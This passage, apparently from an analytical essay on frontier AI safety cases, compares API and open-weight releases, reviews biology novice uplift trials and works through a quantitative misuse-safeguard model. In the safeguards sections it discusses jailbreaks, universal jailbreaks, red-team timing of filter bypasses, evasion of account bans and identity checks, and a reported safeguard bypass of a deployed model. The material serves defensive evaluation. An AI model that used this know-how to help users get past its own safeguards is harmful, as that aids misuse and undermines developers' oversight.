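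Goemans and colleagues could reasonably call novel attacks speculative in 2024, when no language model had led to any. The results from Zero Energy make that judgement harder to defend. Help Net Security reports that the two successful models formed hypotheses about the network's defences and designed experiments to test them, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. Finding a new technique against an ordinary company network falls short of inventing a new form of attack, but a developer of a similar model should no longer treat C2.2 as a formality.

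### The same claim for an API and for public weights

The top claim has to change with the release. For an API, a developer could write:

> Offering version 1 of our model through our API to any paying customer, without fine-tuning, will not pose unacceptable cyber risk over the next twelve months. We monitor its use and can withdraw it within seven days if a new kind of attack appears.

For a release of weights, it would have to write something like this:

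> Publishing the weights of version 1 does not pose unacceptable cyber risk, even though anyone can copy them, retrain them and run them in private. We cannot see most of this use or withdraw the weights.

The test score could be exactly the same in both cases, but it supports much less of the second claim.

| Part of the template | API release | Weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic setting (C2.1) | Prompts and tools that customers can add | Also any retraining, by anyone |
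| Monitoring (E2.1) | Traffic through the API, plus reports of attacks | Mostly reports of attacks |
| Revising the case (E2.2) | Can lead to new limits or withdrawal | Can lead to warnings, but not to a recall |
| Emergency withdrawal (E2.3) | Possible, if the developer acts | No evidence can support it |
| Tracking enhancements (E8.2) | Public tools, and some signs in the traffic | Public tools and published versions, but not private ones |
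| Fine-tuning tests (E8.3) | Useful as a check for hidden ability | Essential, because attackers can fine-tune too |
| Test score (C7.1) | Holds for the version tested | Holds for the version tested |

The most important safeguard lost when a model is published is the ability to withdraw it in an emergency. In the calculation by Barrett and colleagues, the 80% becomes zero, which makes the whole product zero however good the monitoring is. The limit on losses also fails, because it covers only the seven days before the model goes offline, and copies of a published model can stay in use for years. A developer could keep the revision policy and the emergency protocol, but neither would stop anyone from using the model.

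The conventional half is also weaker, though less obviously, because the analyst can download a version that someone more skilled has improved. Developers can partly prepare for this by fine-tuning a model for attacks before releasing its weights, but they have to guess how much others will improve it later. Goemans and colleagues ask for more foresight in such cases but don't say how much is enough.

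A developer that releases a model through an API may still lack good evidence for some rows. If it keeps no record of some customers' requests, its monitoring is weaker than the first claim suggests, and if it has never practised an emergency withdrawal, it can't be confident of completing one in a day. But it can fix both problems after release.

### An inability argument that needs an off switch

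Goemans and colleagues define inability as the system not being capable of something "even absent any safeguards", and a safeguard as a technical or social mechanism for preventing, mitigating or managing the risks of deployment. Monitoring for new attacks and taking the model offline both fit the second definition, so half of their inability argument relies on what they call safeguards.

One could defend them by separating the measures by purpose. A developer that monitors attacks and revises its safety case may only be checking whether the model still lacks the ability, which is compatible with an inability claim. Emergency withdrawal is harder to explain this way because it is useful only if the model turns out to have the ability. It then protects people by removing access, which makes it a control measure.

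A narrower defence is that only the conventional half may be meant to show inability, since the phrase about absent safeguards appears in C2.1 but not in C2.2. This is probably the fairest reading of the template, but it means the case as a whole rests partly on inability and partly on control.

Even C2.1 is ambiguous. Keeping the weights private for safety reasons is arguably a safeguard too. If so, then on a strict reading C2.1 must hold for a retrained copy of the model, whether the developer releases the weights or offers only an API. On a loose reading, it covers only what customers can realistically do. A safety case should state which reading it uses, because a test without fine-tuning might be adequate for the loose reading but not for the strict one.

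A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* quotes the underlying paper as saying that a harm inability argument "could be absolute or limited to a given deployment setting". A limited argument can be good, as long as nobody later uses it to justify publishing the model's weights.

Combining the two kinds of argument can also strengthen a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a case that began as an inability argument about scheming and later added control measures. Many of its defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument alone, but they matter less here because the case relies heavily on safeguards. The paper finds a strong case for removing the inability branch. A developer with an API could likewise rely on safeguards against cyberattacks if its model scored above the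 apprentice threshold.

A developer that publishes weights has much less to rely on. It would need a wide margin in the half of the argument about conventional attacks, and some other argument about novel ones. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience when nobody can foresee the hazard, which here would mean arguing that power companies and other targets could withstand or recover from a new kind of attack. That might be true, but the evidence would have to come from the targets, not from tests of the model.

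## Trials of novices in biology and the access their participants had

Few developers have run human uplift trials, in which some people have a model's help and others don't. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists one trial by Anthropic and none by the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Some of the best evidence comes from biology, because developers and governments worry that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Three trials gave novices AI models, mostly from the first half of 2025. In one, people with AI were no more likely to finish a sequence of laboratory tasks than people without it. In the other two, participants worked at a computer, and AI helped them a lot. The trials also differed in which safeguards were on, so a developer can't simply cite whichever result suits its planned release.

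### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest of the three trials took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half of the participants came from biological subjects. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

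The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They also got GPT-5 during the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before it ended. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone and received safety training but no technical instruction. Hong and colleagues did not let them study between sessions, which a real attacker could do.

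The participants' five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, though the difference in growing cells was close to significant, with 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeding. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that difference was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

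Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, 21 of which were reached by more people in the AI group than in the comparison group. Active Site, which ran the trial, gives the count as 16 of 17 in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* By either count, the models seem to have helped people start and get further, though very few finished.

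One reason the models didn't help more is that they often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and novices may not know enough to notice. Another may be that people didn't use them well. Four in ten never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

### How much uplift the trial could have missed

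In the main result, the two groups differed by one person. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish: 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group. They chose a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a gap of that size. In a companion forecasting study, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The tasks turned out to be much harder than the researchers and forecasters expected.

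Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that people with AI are about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%. They added this analysis after the fact because the planned ones had too little statistical power, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

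A developer could reasonably cite this trial as evidence against a fivefold uplift for people like its participants, but not as evidence of no uplift. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* addresses the separate question of how much a given uplift would add to the danger. It reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

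### Plans and answers on a screen

Anthropic found a larger effect when it tested planning. It gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to its May 2025 system card (a safety report released with a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. One group had only basic internet resources. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the dangers of its models, says the internet is the right comparison because it is the alternative people can most easily reach.

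The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant still made critical errors.

Before the trial, Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out dangerous uplift, and released the model with the stronger protections that its policy calls ASL-3. That caution was sensible because the groups were so small. The card gives the two scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from 1.7 to 3.6, well past 2.8.

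Anthropic's 2.8 is a ratio of marks for written plans, so it is not directly comparable with the laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62, which is for a ratio of people's chances of completing a physical task.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also found a large effect. They gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems from eight benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI answered more than 17% correctly, compared with about 5% for those using only the internet. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5.

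On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices could take up to an hour and a half on at least three of those four benchmarks. With equal time, the experts might have stayed ahead, so the result doesn't clearly meet a test like the one Goemans and colleagues proposed for cyberattacks, in which a model gives uplift if it raises a person to a higher tier.

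On the one benchmark where AI didn't help, Zhang and colleagues had given all the participants the key scientific paper, and the internet group scored slightly higher than the AI group. They suspect that providing the paper removed much of the work a model could have done, which was to find the right source. If so, measured uplift depends on what the comparison group has as well as on what the model can do. A trial whose volunteers start with good material could understate how much a model would help an attacker who starts with nothing.

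Luca Righetti, who worked on the laboratory trial, describes the same gap between models' test scores and novices' laboratory results in a post published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A few months later, novices with access to o3 and several other leading models were no more likely than the other participants to complete the core tasks.

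Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for a real attack, which would also require practical skill, materials and persistence. The laboratory trial comes closer, but its participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

The three results are compatible, because a model could greatly improve a novice's plan but help little with the laboratory work. If an attack needs both, the laboratory work may be what stops a novice who works alone. It would be less of an obstacle for a group that includes a trained technician, and none of these trials tested such a group. A developer that relies on the laboratory result therefore has to limit its claim to people who work alone and lack practical skill.

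### Which safeguards were on

Participants in Anthropic's trial used Claude with its safeguards removed. It was still a hosted product with a research tool attached, and they could not retrain it.

The laboratory trial is harder to classify. Hong and colleagues write that the models "did not have safety classifiers enabled", meaning the separate filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. But companies also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and Hong and colleagues don't say whether that training was still in place. It may not have affected the results much, since the participants were asking about ordinary laboratory skills, and there is less reason to refuse those questions than questions about a dangerous virus. Still, a developer shouldn't describe this as a trial of unsafeguarded models.

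Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on. They report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting information that could be misused, and conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder this kind of use.

The 89.6% is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from participants' free-text notes about their work, not from a survey question. A language model labelled the notes that mentioned trouble with refusals. The figure is the share with no such mention, so it includes anyone who met a refusal and didn't write about it. The published percentages also can't come from a group of 57 people or fewer. They fit a total of 77, so the analysis probably counted some people more than once.

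The scores are better evidence. Accuracy more than tripled with the safeguards on, so the safeguards can't have blocked most of the help. They did block some prompts when Zhang and colleagues ran four models without human participants on the longest virology problem, where two of the models refused most or all of the prompts. But the participants had several companies' models and could switch if one refused. A developer's refusals may therefore work well and still not stop a person who has an account with a competitor.

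The trial also didn't test every measure a developer might count as a safeguard. The platform logged participants' queries, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that anyone lost access because of them. An attacker with a real account might lose access that way.

### Carrying a result to another access level

Whether a developer can use a trial run at one access level in a safety case for another depends on the trial's result.

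If novices in a trial got little help from a model with few safeguards, they should also get little help when access is more restricted, since adding refusals and filters shouldn't make the model more useful to them. But if the trial used a model with strong safeguards, the result doesn't carry over to freer access, because the safeguards may be the reason the novices got so little help.

If novices gain a lot from a model with its safeguards on, they should gain at least as much from an equally capable model without them. But a large uplift from a model without safeguards doesn't show that the public version is dangerous, since its safeguards might block the help. A developer who argues that the public version is safe for this reason is making a control argument, and needs separate evidence that the safeguards do block the help.

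Applied to the kinds of access in the three trials, and to one kind that none of them tested, the rule gives the following.

| What participants can use | Trial | What little uplift would support | What clear uplift would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with safeguards on | Zhang and colleagues | A claim about the same service while its safeguards stay in place, and very little about released weights | Concern about that service, and about released weights of similar ability |
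| Models with filters off and refusals possibly on | Hong and colleagues | A claim about the public service, and a weaker one about a version that never refuses | Concern about any service without those filters |
| An unsafeguarded model that the developer hosts | Anthropic | A claim about the public service, and about released weights that nobody has trained to be more capable | Concern about released weights, and a need to show that safeguards protect the public service |
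| A copy that specialists have retrained for the task | None of the three | A claim about released weights, unless attackers could retrain the model better | Concern about released weights, and possibly about a fine-tuning service |

Freer access doesn't always include everything the restricted version offers, though the rule assumes it does. A hosted product may come with web search and research tools that a person running a downloaded copy would have to set up themselves. Participants in the computer-based study used Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on more than a third of their tasks with AI. An open model without similar tools might help them less, even if it had no safeguards.

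The rule also applies only when the people, tasks and models are similar. The laboratory trial is reasonable evidence that the public versions of the same models, with their filters on, would not have given similar students a very large uplift on similar tasks over eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about a biology graduate with a year to work. It provides almost no evidence about a copy further trained on biology, because nobody in the trial had one. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", but a developer needs roughly that estimate before it publishes a model's weights.

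A trial result carried over to another access level is no stronger than the original. If the trial could have missed a doubling at one level, the developer has to allow for a doubling at the next.

A developer also has to consider whose models the participants used. In both the laboratory trial and the computer-based study, participants could combine models from several companies. If all the models together gave little help, any one of them alone probably would have given little too. But a large uplift from the whole set doesn't show how much a particular model contributed, or how much difference withholding one company's models would have made. Anthropic's trial used only Claude, so its result is easier to use in a safety case for Claude.

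Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released. The uplift it measured was well below its threshold, and it did not expect further testing to change its decision. Still, it was applying a reassuring result from a weaker model to a stronger one, which the rule doesn't permit without further evidence, even when both models come from the same company.

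### Older models and inexperienced users

Laboratory trials are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Later models seem to help more, at least with written work. In a virology trial described in *RSP Evaluations*, a set of third-party notes on a newer Anthropic system card, people using Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. Nobody in that trial produced a complete protocol, and the figures don't show whether Mythos Preview would help more in a laboratory. But a developer can't assume that a result from mid-2025 still holds for Mythos Preview.

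An old trial may be more useful for open models, which tend to reach a given level of ability later than the leading closed models. If an open model in 2026 is about as capable in biology as the closed models of mid-2025, the laboratory trial is relevant to it, but the developer would still have to test what retraining adds.

People also improve at using a model that stays the same. In the computer-based study, novices with AI scored 0.25 on a molecular biology benchmark, while the best model working alone scored 0.49, so the novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying its answers. In the simulated network attack, by contrast, the concern was that a person could improve on the model's performance by helping it when it got stuck.

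The laboratory trial shows signs of the same problem, and Hong and colleagues think it may understate what more proficient novices could achieve. Participants had only four hours of training, and someone who spends a year learning which questions to ask and when to distrust an answer might get more help. A developer can repeat the trial as its users become more skilled, but if the results are worse, adding restrictions will work only if the developer has kept the weights private.

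## A safety case that counts identity checks and account bans

If a model gives novices real uplift without safeguards, its developer has to base the safety case on safeguards, as Shah and colleagues also conclude. The developer needs to show how much protection those safeguards give, and a list of filters and identity checks doesn't show that.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through such an argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, for a hypothetical assistant that people use through an API. Joshua Clymer also led the work on *Safety Cases*, and three of the six authors are from AISI. Clymer and colleagues assume that, without safeguards, the assistant gives novices real uplift. The developer claims that, with safeguards, it adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, which they call T and which could be a number of deaths a year or a sum of money.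 They leave the kind of harm open, though parts of their argument refer to novices developing pathogens.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* aims to connect tests of safeguards to decisions about release. A developer may know that its testers needed thirty hours to defeat a filter without knowing whether thirty hours is enough. Clymer and colleagues therefore express every safeguard as the extra time an attacker needs, then estimate how much harm that delay prevents.

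### How safeguards cost an attacker time

The hypothetical assistant has six safeguards. Several of them deal with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | How it costs a novice time |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the assistant to turn down requests that could help cause the harm | They have to look for a jailbreak |
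| Filters | Blocks harmful requests and answers, and logs each incident | They have to get past the filters too, and failed tries count against them |
| Account bans | Suspends, warns and then bans people who keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities | They need a new account |
| Know-your-customer (KYC) checks | Verifies who a user is before opening an account | A new account is hard to get, and asking for one may arouse suspicion |
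| Jailbreak bounty | Pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys any on black markets that a novice could afford | They find fewer ready-made jailbreaks |
| Patching | Retrains the assistant and filters every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it knows about | A method that worked yesterday may fail today |

In this design, the identity checks are mainly there to make bans last. If anyone could open a new account with a new email address, a ban would delay an attacker by only a few minutes.

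To measure the time, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unsafeguarded assistant's answer. The developer plots a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the tester had fulfilled after each hour of trying, and combines these curves into one estimate.

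Clymer and colleagues want this estimate to err towards overstating the danger, so they give the red team several advantages. The testers have experience defeating safeguards, can start with whichever requests look easiest, and have at least as much money and information as a novice. They earn bonuses for succeeding and own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

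AISI timed its own experts as they tried to defeat the protections against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes with one model and over 7 hours with the other. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer but doesn't say how long. These times cover only the search for a jailbreak that works on many requests, while the safety case requires an estimate of how much time the safeguards continue to add after one is found.

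### Why account bans have their own test

If the developer kept banning its testers, they would spend much of their time getting new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. The results would also vary more between testers. Clymer and colleagues therefore split the work between two red teams. In the main test, nobody loses an account, but the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. The second red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts despite the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

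Suppose a novice works with the unsafeguarded assistant for a 40-hour week. With the safeguards on, getting the same answers takes an extra 20 hours of jailbreaking and leads to four bans. If each new account takes 15 hours to get, the bans add 60 hours and the safeguards add 80 in total, so the same work takes three weeks. If weaker identity checks let the novice replace an account in 5 hours, the safeguards add only 40 hours and the work takes two weeks, even though the assistant and its filters are the same.

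Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer needs to run the ban test only once for a given set of identity checks. That seems optimistic, because people may find quicker ways around the checks after release, just as they find new jailbreaks. They propose retesting the other safeguards throughout deployment, and the ban penalty should be retested too.

Patching is also hard to test realistically. A tester who finds a jailbreak could use it on all the test requests in an afternoon, before the next daily update. A real attacker would gain little from that, because they can act on only a few answers a day and do the rest of their work away from the assistant. So during the test, the developer patches the system every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can give many testers variations of one and see how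 long each variation stays useful.

### From lost time to expected harm

The next step turns the lost time into an estimate of harm, using what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model (here a set of equations, not an AI model). Let *a* be the number of attempts people make each year and *D* the average damage from a successful one. Attackers differ in how long they are willing to work, and *f(t)* describes how common each length of time *t* is. Finally, *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The expected harm per year is

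R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries. Multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of successes, and multiplying that by the damage gives the expected harm.

The chance of success depends on what attackers can use. Experts estimate p_none, the chance without the assistant, and p_pre, the chance with the unsafeguarded assistant. The safeguard tests help the developer calculate p_post, the chance with the safeguards on. The uplift is then

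uplift = R(post) − R(none).

The published formula for R(none) contains p_pre, which must be a misprint, because the definitions call for p_none. With p_pre, the developer would be comparing its safeguarded assistant with an unsafeguarded one, and any safeguard that worked at all would make the uplift negative.

To calculate p_post, suppose that a novice with the unsafeguarded assistant makes *Q* requests a week, so that *r* requests take *r/Q* weeks. The safeguards add *E(r)* weeks, which is the time from the red team's curves with the penalty for bans included. The two chances of success are related by

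p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

In this model, the safeguards only slow down access to answers and don't make the answers worse. So if a novice needs three weeks to get the answers that the unsafeguarded assistant would give in one, their chance of success after three weeks is the same as it would have been after one week without safeguards.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose people make 10 attempts a year and spend an average of 10 weeks on each. Set D to 1, so that harm is the number of successful attacks. Without the assistant, each week of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, so p_none = 0.001t. With the unsafeguarded assistant, each week adds 0.6 points, so p_pre = 0.006t. Both are proportional to t, so the integral reduces to multiplying by the average length of an attempt. Without the assistant, the expected number of successes a year is 10 × 0.001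 × 10 = 0.1.

| Situation | Chance of success after *t* weeks | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.001t | 0.1 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.006t | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Safeguards triple the time needed | 0.002t | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weaker identity checks, so the time only doubles | 0.003t | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the developer had set T at 0.15 successes a year, the assistant would pass with the stronger identity checks and fail with the weaker ones. Tests of the assistant's capabilities could not reveal this difference. A developer that relaxed its sign-up process to attract more customers would have to redo the calculation, even if it changed nothing else.

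If the safeguards make everything take six times as long, they remove the uplift completely, because the assistant is then no faster than working without it. Beyond that point the formula gives a negative uplift, which would mean that the assistant protects people by wasting attackers' time. Some novices might waste months on it, but a sensible attacker would stop using it, so a cautious developer should treat the uplift as zero.

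The result also depends on whether an attacker has to find a jailbreak once or repeatedly. Suppose that a novice needs 70 hours to find a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any request. That is ten times as long as AISI's expert took in the harder test. If the jailbreak then works for good and nobody bans the account, the novice loses less than two weeks out of ten, and the uplift is still about 0.4. If patching forces the novice to spend another 70 hours for each week's worth of answers, the uplift falls to about 0.12. A developer that reports only how long its filters withstood attack therefore omits the most important factor in this calculation, which is whether the attacker has to repeat that work.

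Each time the developer patches a weakness or bans an account, attackers must put in more effort to get around the safeguards. The developer can do this only while it is the one running the assistant. Once the weights are public, attackers can avoid nearly all of this effort, and the uplift returns to roughly 0.5.

### One month to respond

A safeguard test before release poorly predicts how well the safeguards will work in later months, because many more people will be looking for jailbreaks and some will share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore add three rules. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps the red team working for as long as the assistant is available, and lets the testers look for jailbreaks online as a novice would. If the estimates suggest that the risk will rise above T, the developer corrects the problem within one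 month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of one month is arbitrary, so they use a simulation to check whether it is short enough. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. The risk rises gradually because an attack takes weeks or months of work, and most of the people who benefit from the jailbreak are only partway through. With the settings they chose, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold.

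The simulation must also account for people who are partway through an attempt when the safeguards fail. In the invented example, a novice who has worked for six weeks under the stronger safeguards has a 1.2% chance of success, the same as after two weeks with the unsafeguarded assistant. If the safeguards fail at that point, the novice progresses at the faster rate and reaches 3.6% after another four weeks, compared with 2% if the safeguards had held. The published pseudocode appears to add the first 1.2% twice, giving 4.8%. If the real simulation does the same, it overstates the risk, and the true delay would be somewhat longer than three months.

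The three months start when the safeguards fail, but the developer's month starts only when it identifies the problem, so in this simulation the developer would have about two months to notice. That may be plenty if someone posts the jailbreak publicly, but much too little if a small group keeps it secret. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try, although news that a powerful model has lost its protections might encourage them.

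Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a heavily safeguarded model for general use, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The company restored access on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

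By that record, a developer can withdraw a model almost immediately and return it with a fix in under three weeks, within the month. However, Anthropic withdrew the model because of a government order, not because its own estimate of the risk had crossed a threshold. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and that the severity of the problem is still disputed. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same software flaws. A one-month rule doesn't settle a dispute like this, because the month starts only when the developer accepts that the problem is serious.

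The episode also shows why developers should not treat identity checks as one general safeguard. A check that stops a banned person from coming back may reveal nothing about their nationality. In a safety case, the developer should state what it verifies about its users and which part of the argument depends on that verification.

Even a prompt response comes too late for some attacks. Clymer and colleagues say a one-month response is too slow if a jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, and leave such fast attacks as an open question. Their model assumes nobody can succeed in less than two weeks. That may be reasonable for making a pathogen, but seems doubtful for some cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra typically got through AISI's hardest simulated network in less than a day, so an attacker who already had a foothold in a similar real network could finish long before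 the developer met to discuss the problem.

### Attackers and costs outside the model

The developer also has to claim that the assistant can raise the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular path to harm. A novice here is a "lone wolf" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. That budget is much larger than the $1,000 that Goemans and colleagues gave their attackers, but the definition still excludes organised groups and anyone with training. A trained person might need less time for each step, and a group could include someone who is good at jailbreaking. The developer relies on expert judgement to claim that the assistant doesn't help such people enough to matter. In Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, by contrast, a jailbreak that significantly speeds up experts can get the highest score for capability gain.

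In this model, the assistant affects risk only through time. The number of attempts and the damage from each success stay the same whether or not anyone has access to the assistant. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives good reason to doubt this, at least for cyberattacks. It presents nine risk models in which AI can change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, so the results are weak evidence about the size of each effect.

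In the invented example, suppose that the assistant also leads more people to try, so that attempts rise from 10 to 15 a year. With the stronger safeguards on, the expected number of successes rises to 0.3, and the uplift doubles to 0.2. Weakening the identity checks had the same effect. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that they overstate the risk. Setting *a* to 15 throughout the calculation would instead understate the uplift, giving only 0.15, because it also raises the number of attacks that would have happened without the assistant. The developer would have to set *a* to 20 to get 0.2.

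Counting only time can also make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Someone who has to prove their identity may decide not to try at all, particularly if the developer reports serious cases to the police. The model would count a ban as 15 lost hours even if it frightened the person into giving up.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent. Links between attempts wouldn't by themselves raise the average harm, which is what T limits, because ten linked attempts have the same expected number of successes as ten independent ones if each has the same chance of success. But if attackers share jailbreaks, that chance goes up, because one person's 70 hours of work can save everyone else from repeating it. The continuing red-team tests should catch some of this, since the testers can use whatever appears online. Linked attempts also make it more likely that several attacks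 succeed in the same year, which a limit on the average doesn't control.

Attackers may also change what they ask. The model assumes that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unsafeguarded assistant. Someone who knew that any request might get them banned could save the assistant for the few questions they couldn't answer any other way. They would get less help overall but avoid most of the delay, so safeguards that triple the time for the full set of requests might slow them down very little.

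The baseline can change even if attackers don't. Anthropic's draft scale compares a jailbreak with the other tools available at the time. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, would have been rated serious in December 2021 but would be rated zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. The uplift model also depends on what else is available. If a competitor releases a model that doubles p_none to 0.002t, the uplift from the safeguarded assistant in the example falls from 0.1 to zero. The developer could then truthfully say that its assistant adds no risk, even though the expected number of attacks without it would have doubled.

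All these inputs are uncertain. Clymer and colleagues call their equations a toy model and ask readers to treat the results with caution if a safety case is sensitive to the details. The invented example is very sensitive to them. If p_none were 0.0015t instead of 0.001t, a difference that no existing trial could detect, the uplift with the stronger safeguards would be half as large. Clymer and colleagues still think an uncertain model is generally better than none, and a developer who uses one must at least write down how much time it expects a banned user to lose.

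A developer could respond to the uncertainty by making every estimate pessimistic, but Clymer and colleagues worry that such evaluations would be "crying wolf" and would burden companies for no good reason. Users bear some of the burden too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that people had complained that the model was too restrictive even before Anthropic added the new filter, which blocks harmless programming tasks more often. The formula doesn't account for this burden on users, so a developer that used it alone would always have a reason to add another filter.

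## Offering stronger access to vetted users: Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

A developer can relax strict filters for users whose identity it has checked, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026. In February, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives people more help with security work if they prove who they are. In June, Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Both companies accept that their models could help an attacker, so their safety claims depend on who gets which version.

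### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights. The difference is that Fable 5 has extra classifiers to detect possible misuse. For cybersecurity, a probe first checks the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request) and sends suspicious traffic to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation.

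When classifiers interrupt a session in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. API customers get a refusal unless they have set up a similar fallback. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious, so Opus 4.8 answers most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, but the classifiers interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

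At launch, only partners in Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give some biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards still on. "Mythos 5" can therefore mean more than one kind of access, so a safety case needs to specify which safeguards apply to each group. Anthropic kept the same arrangement in September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

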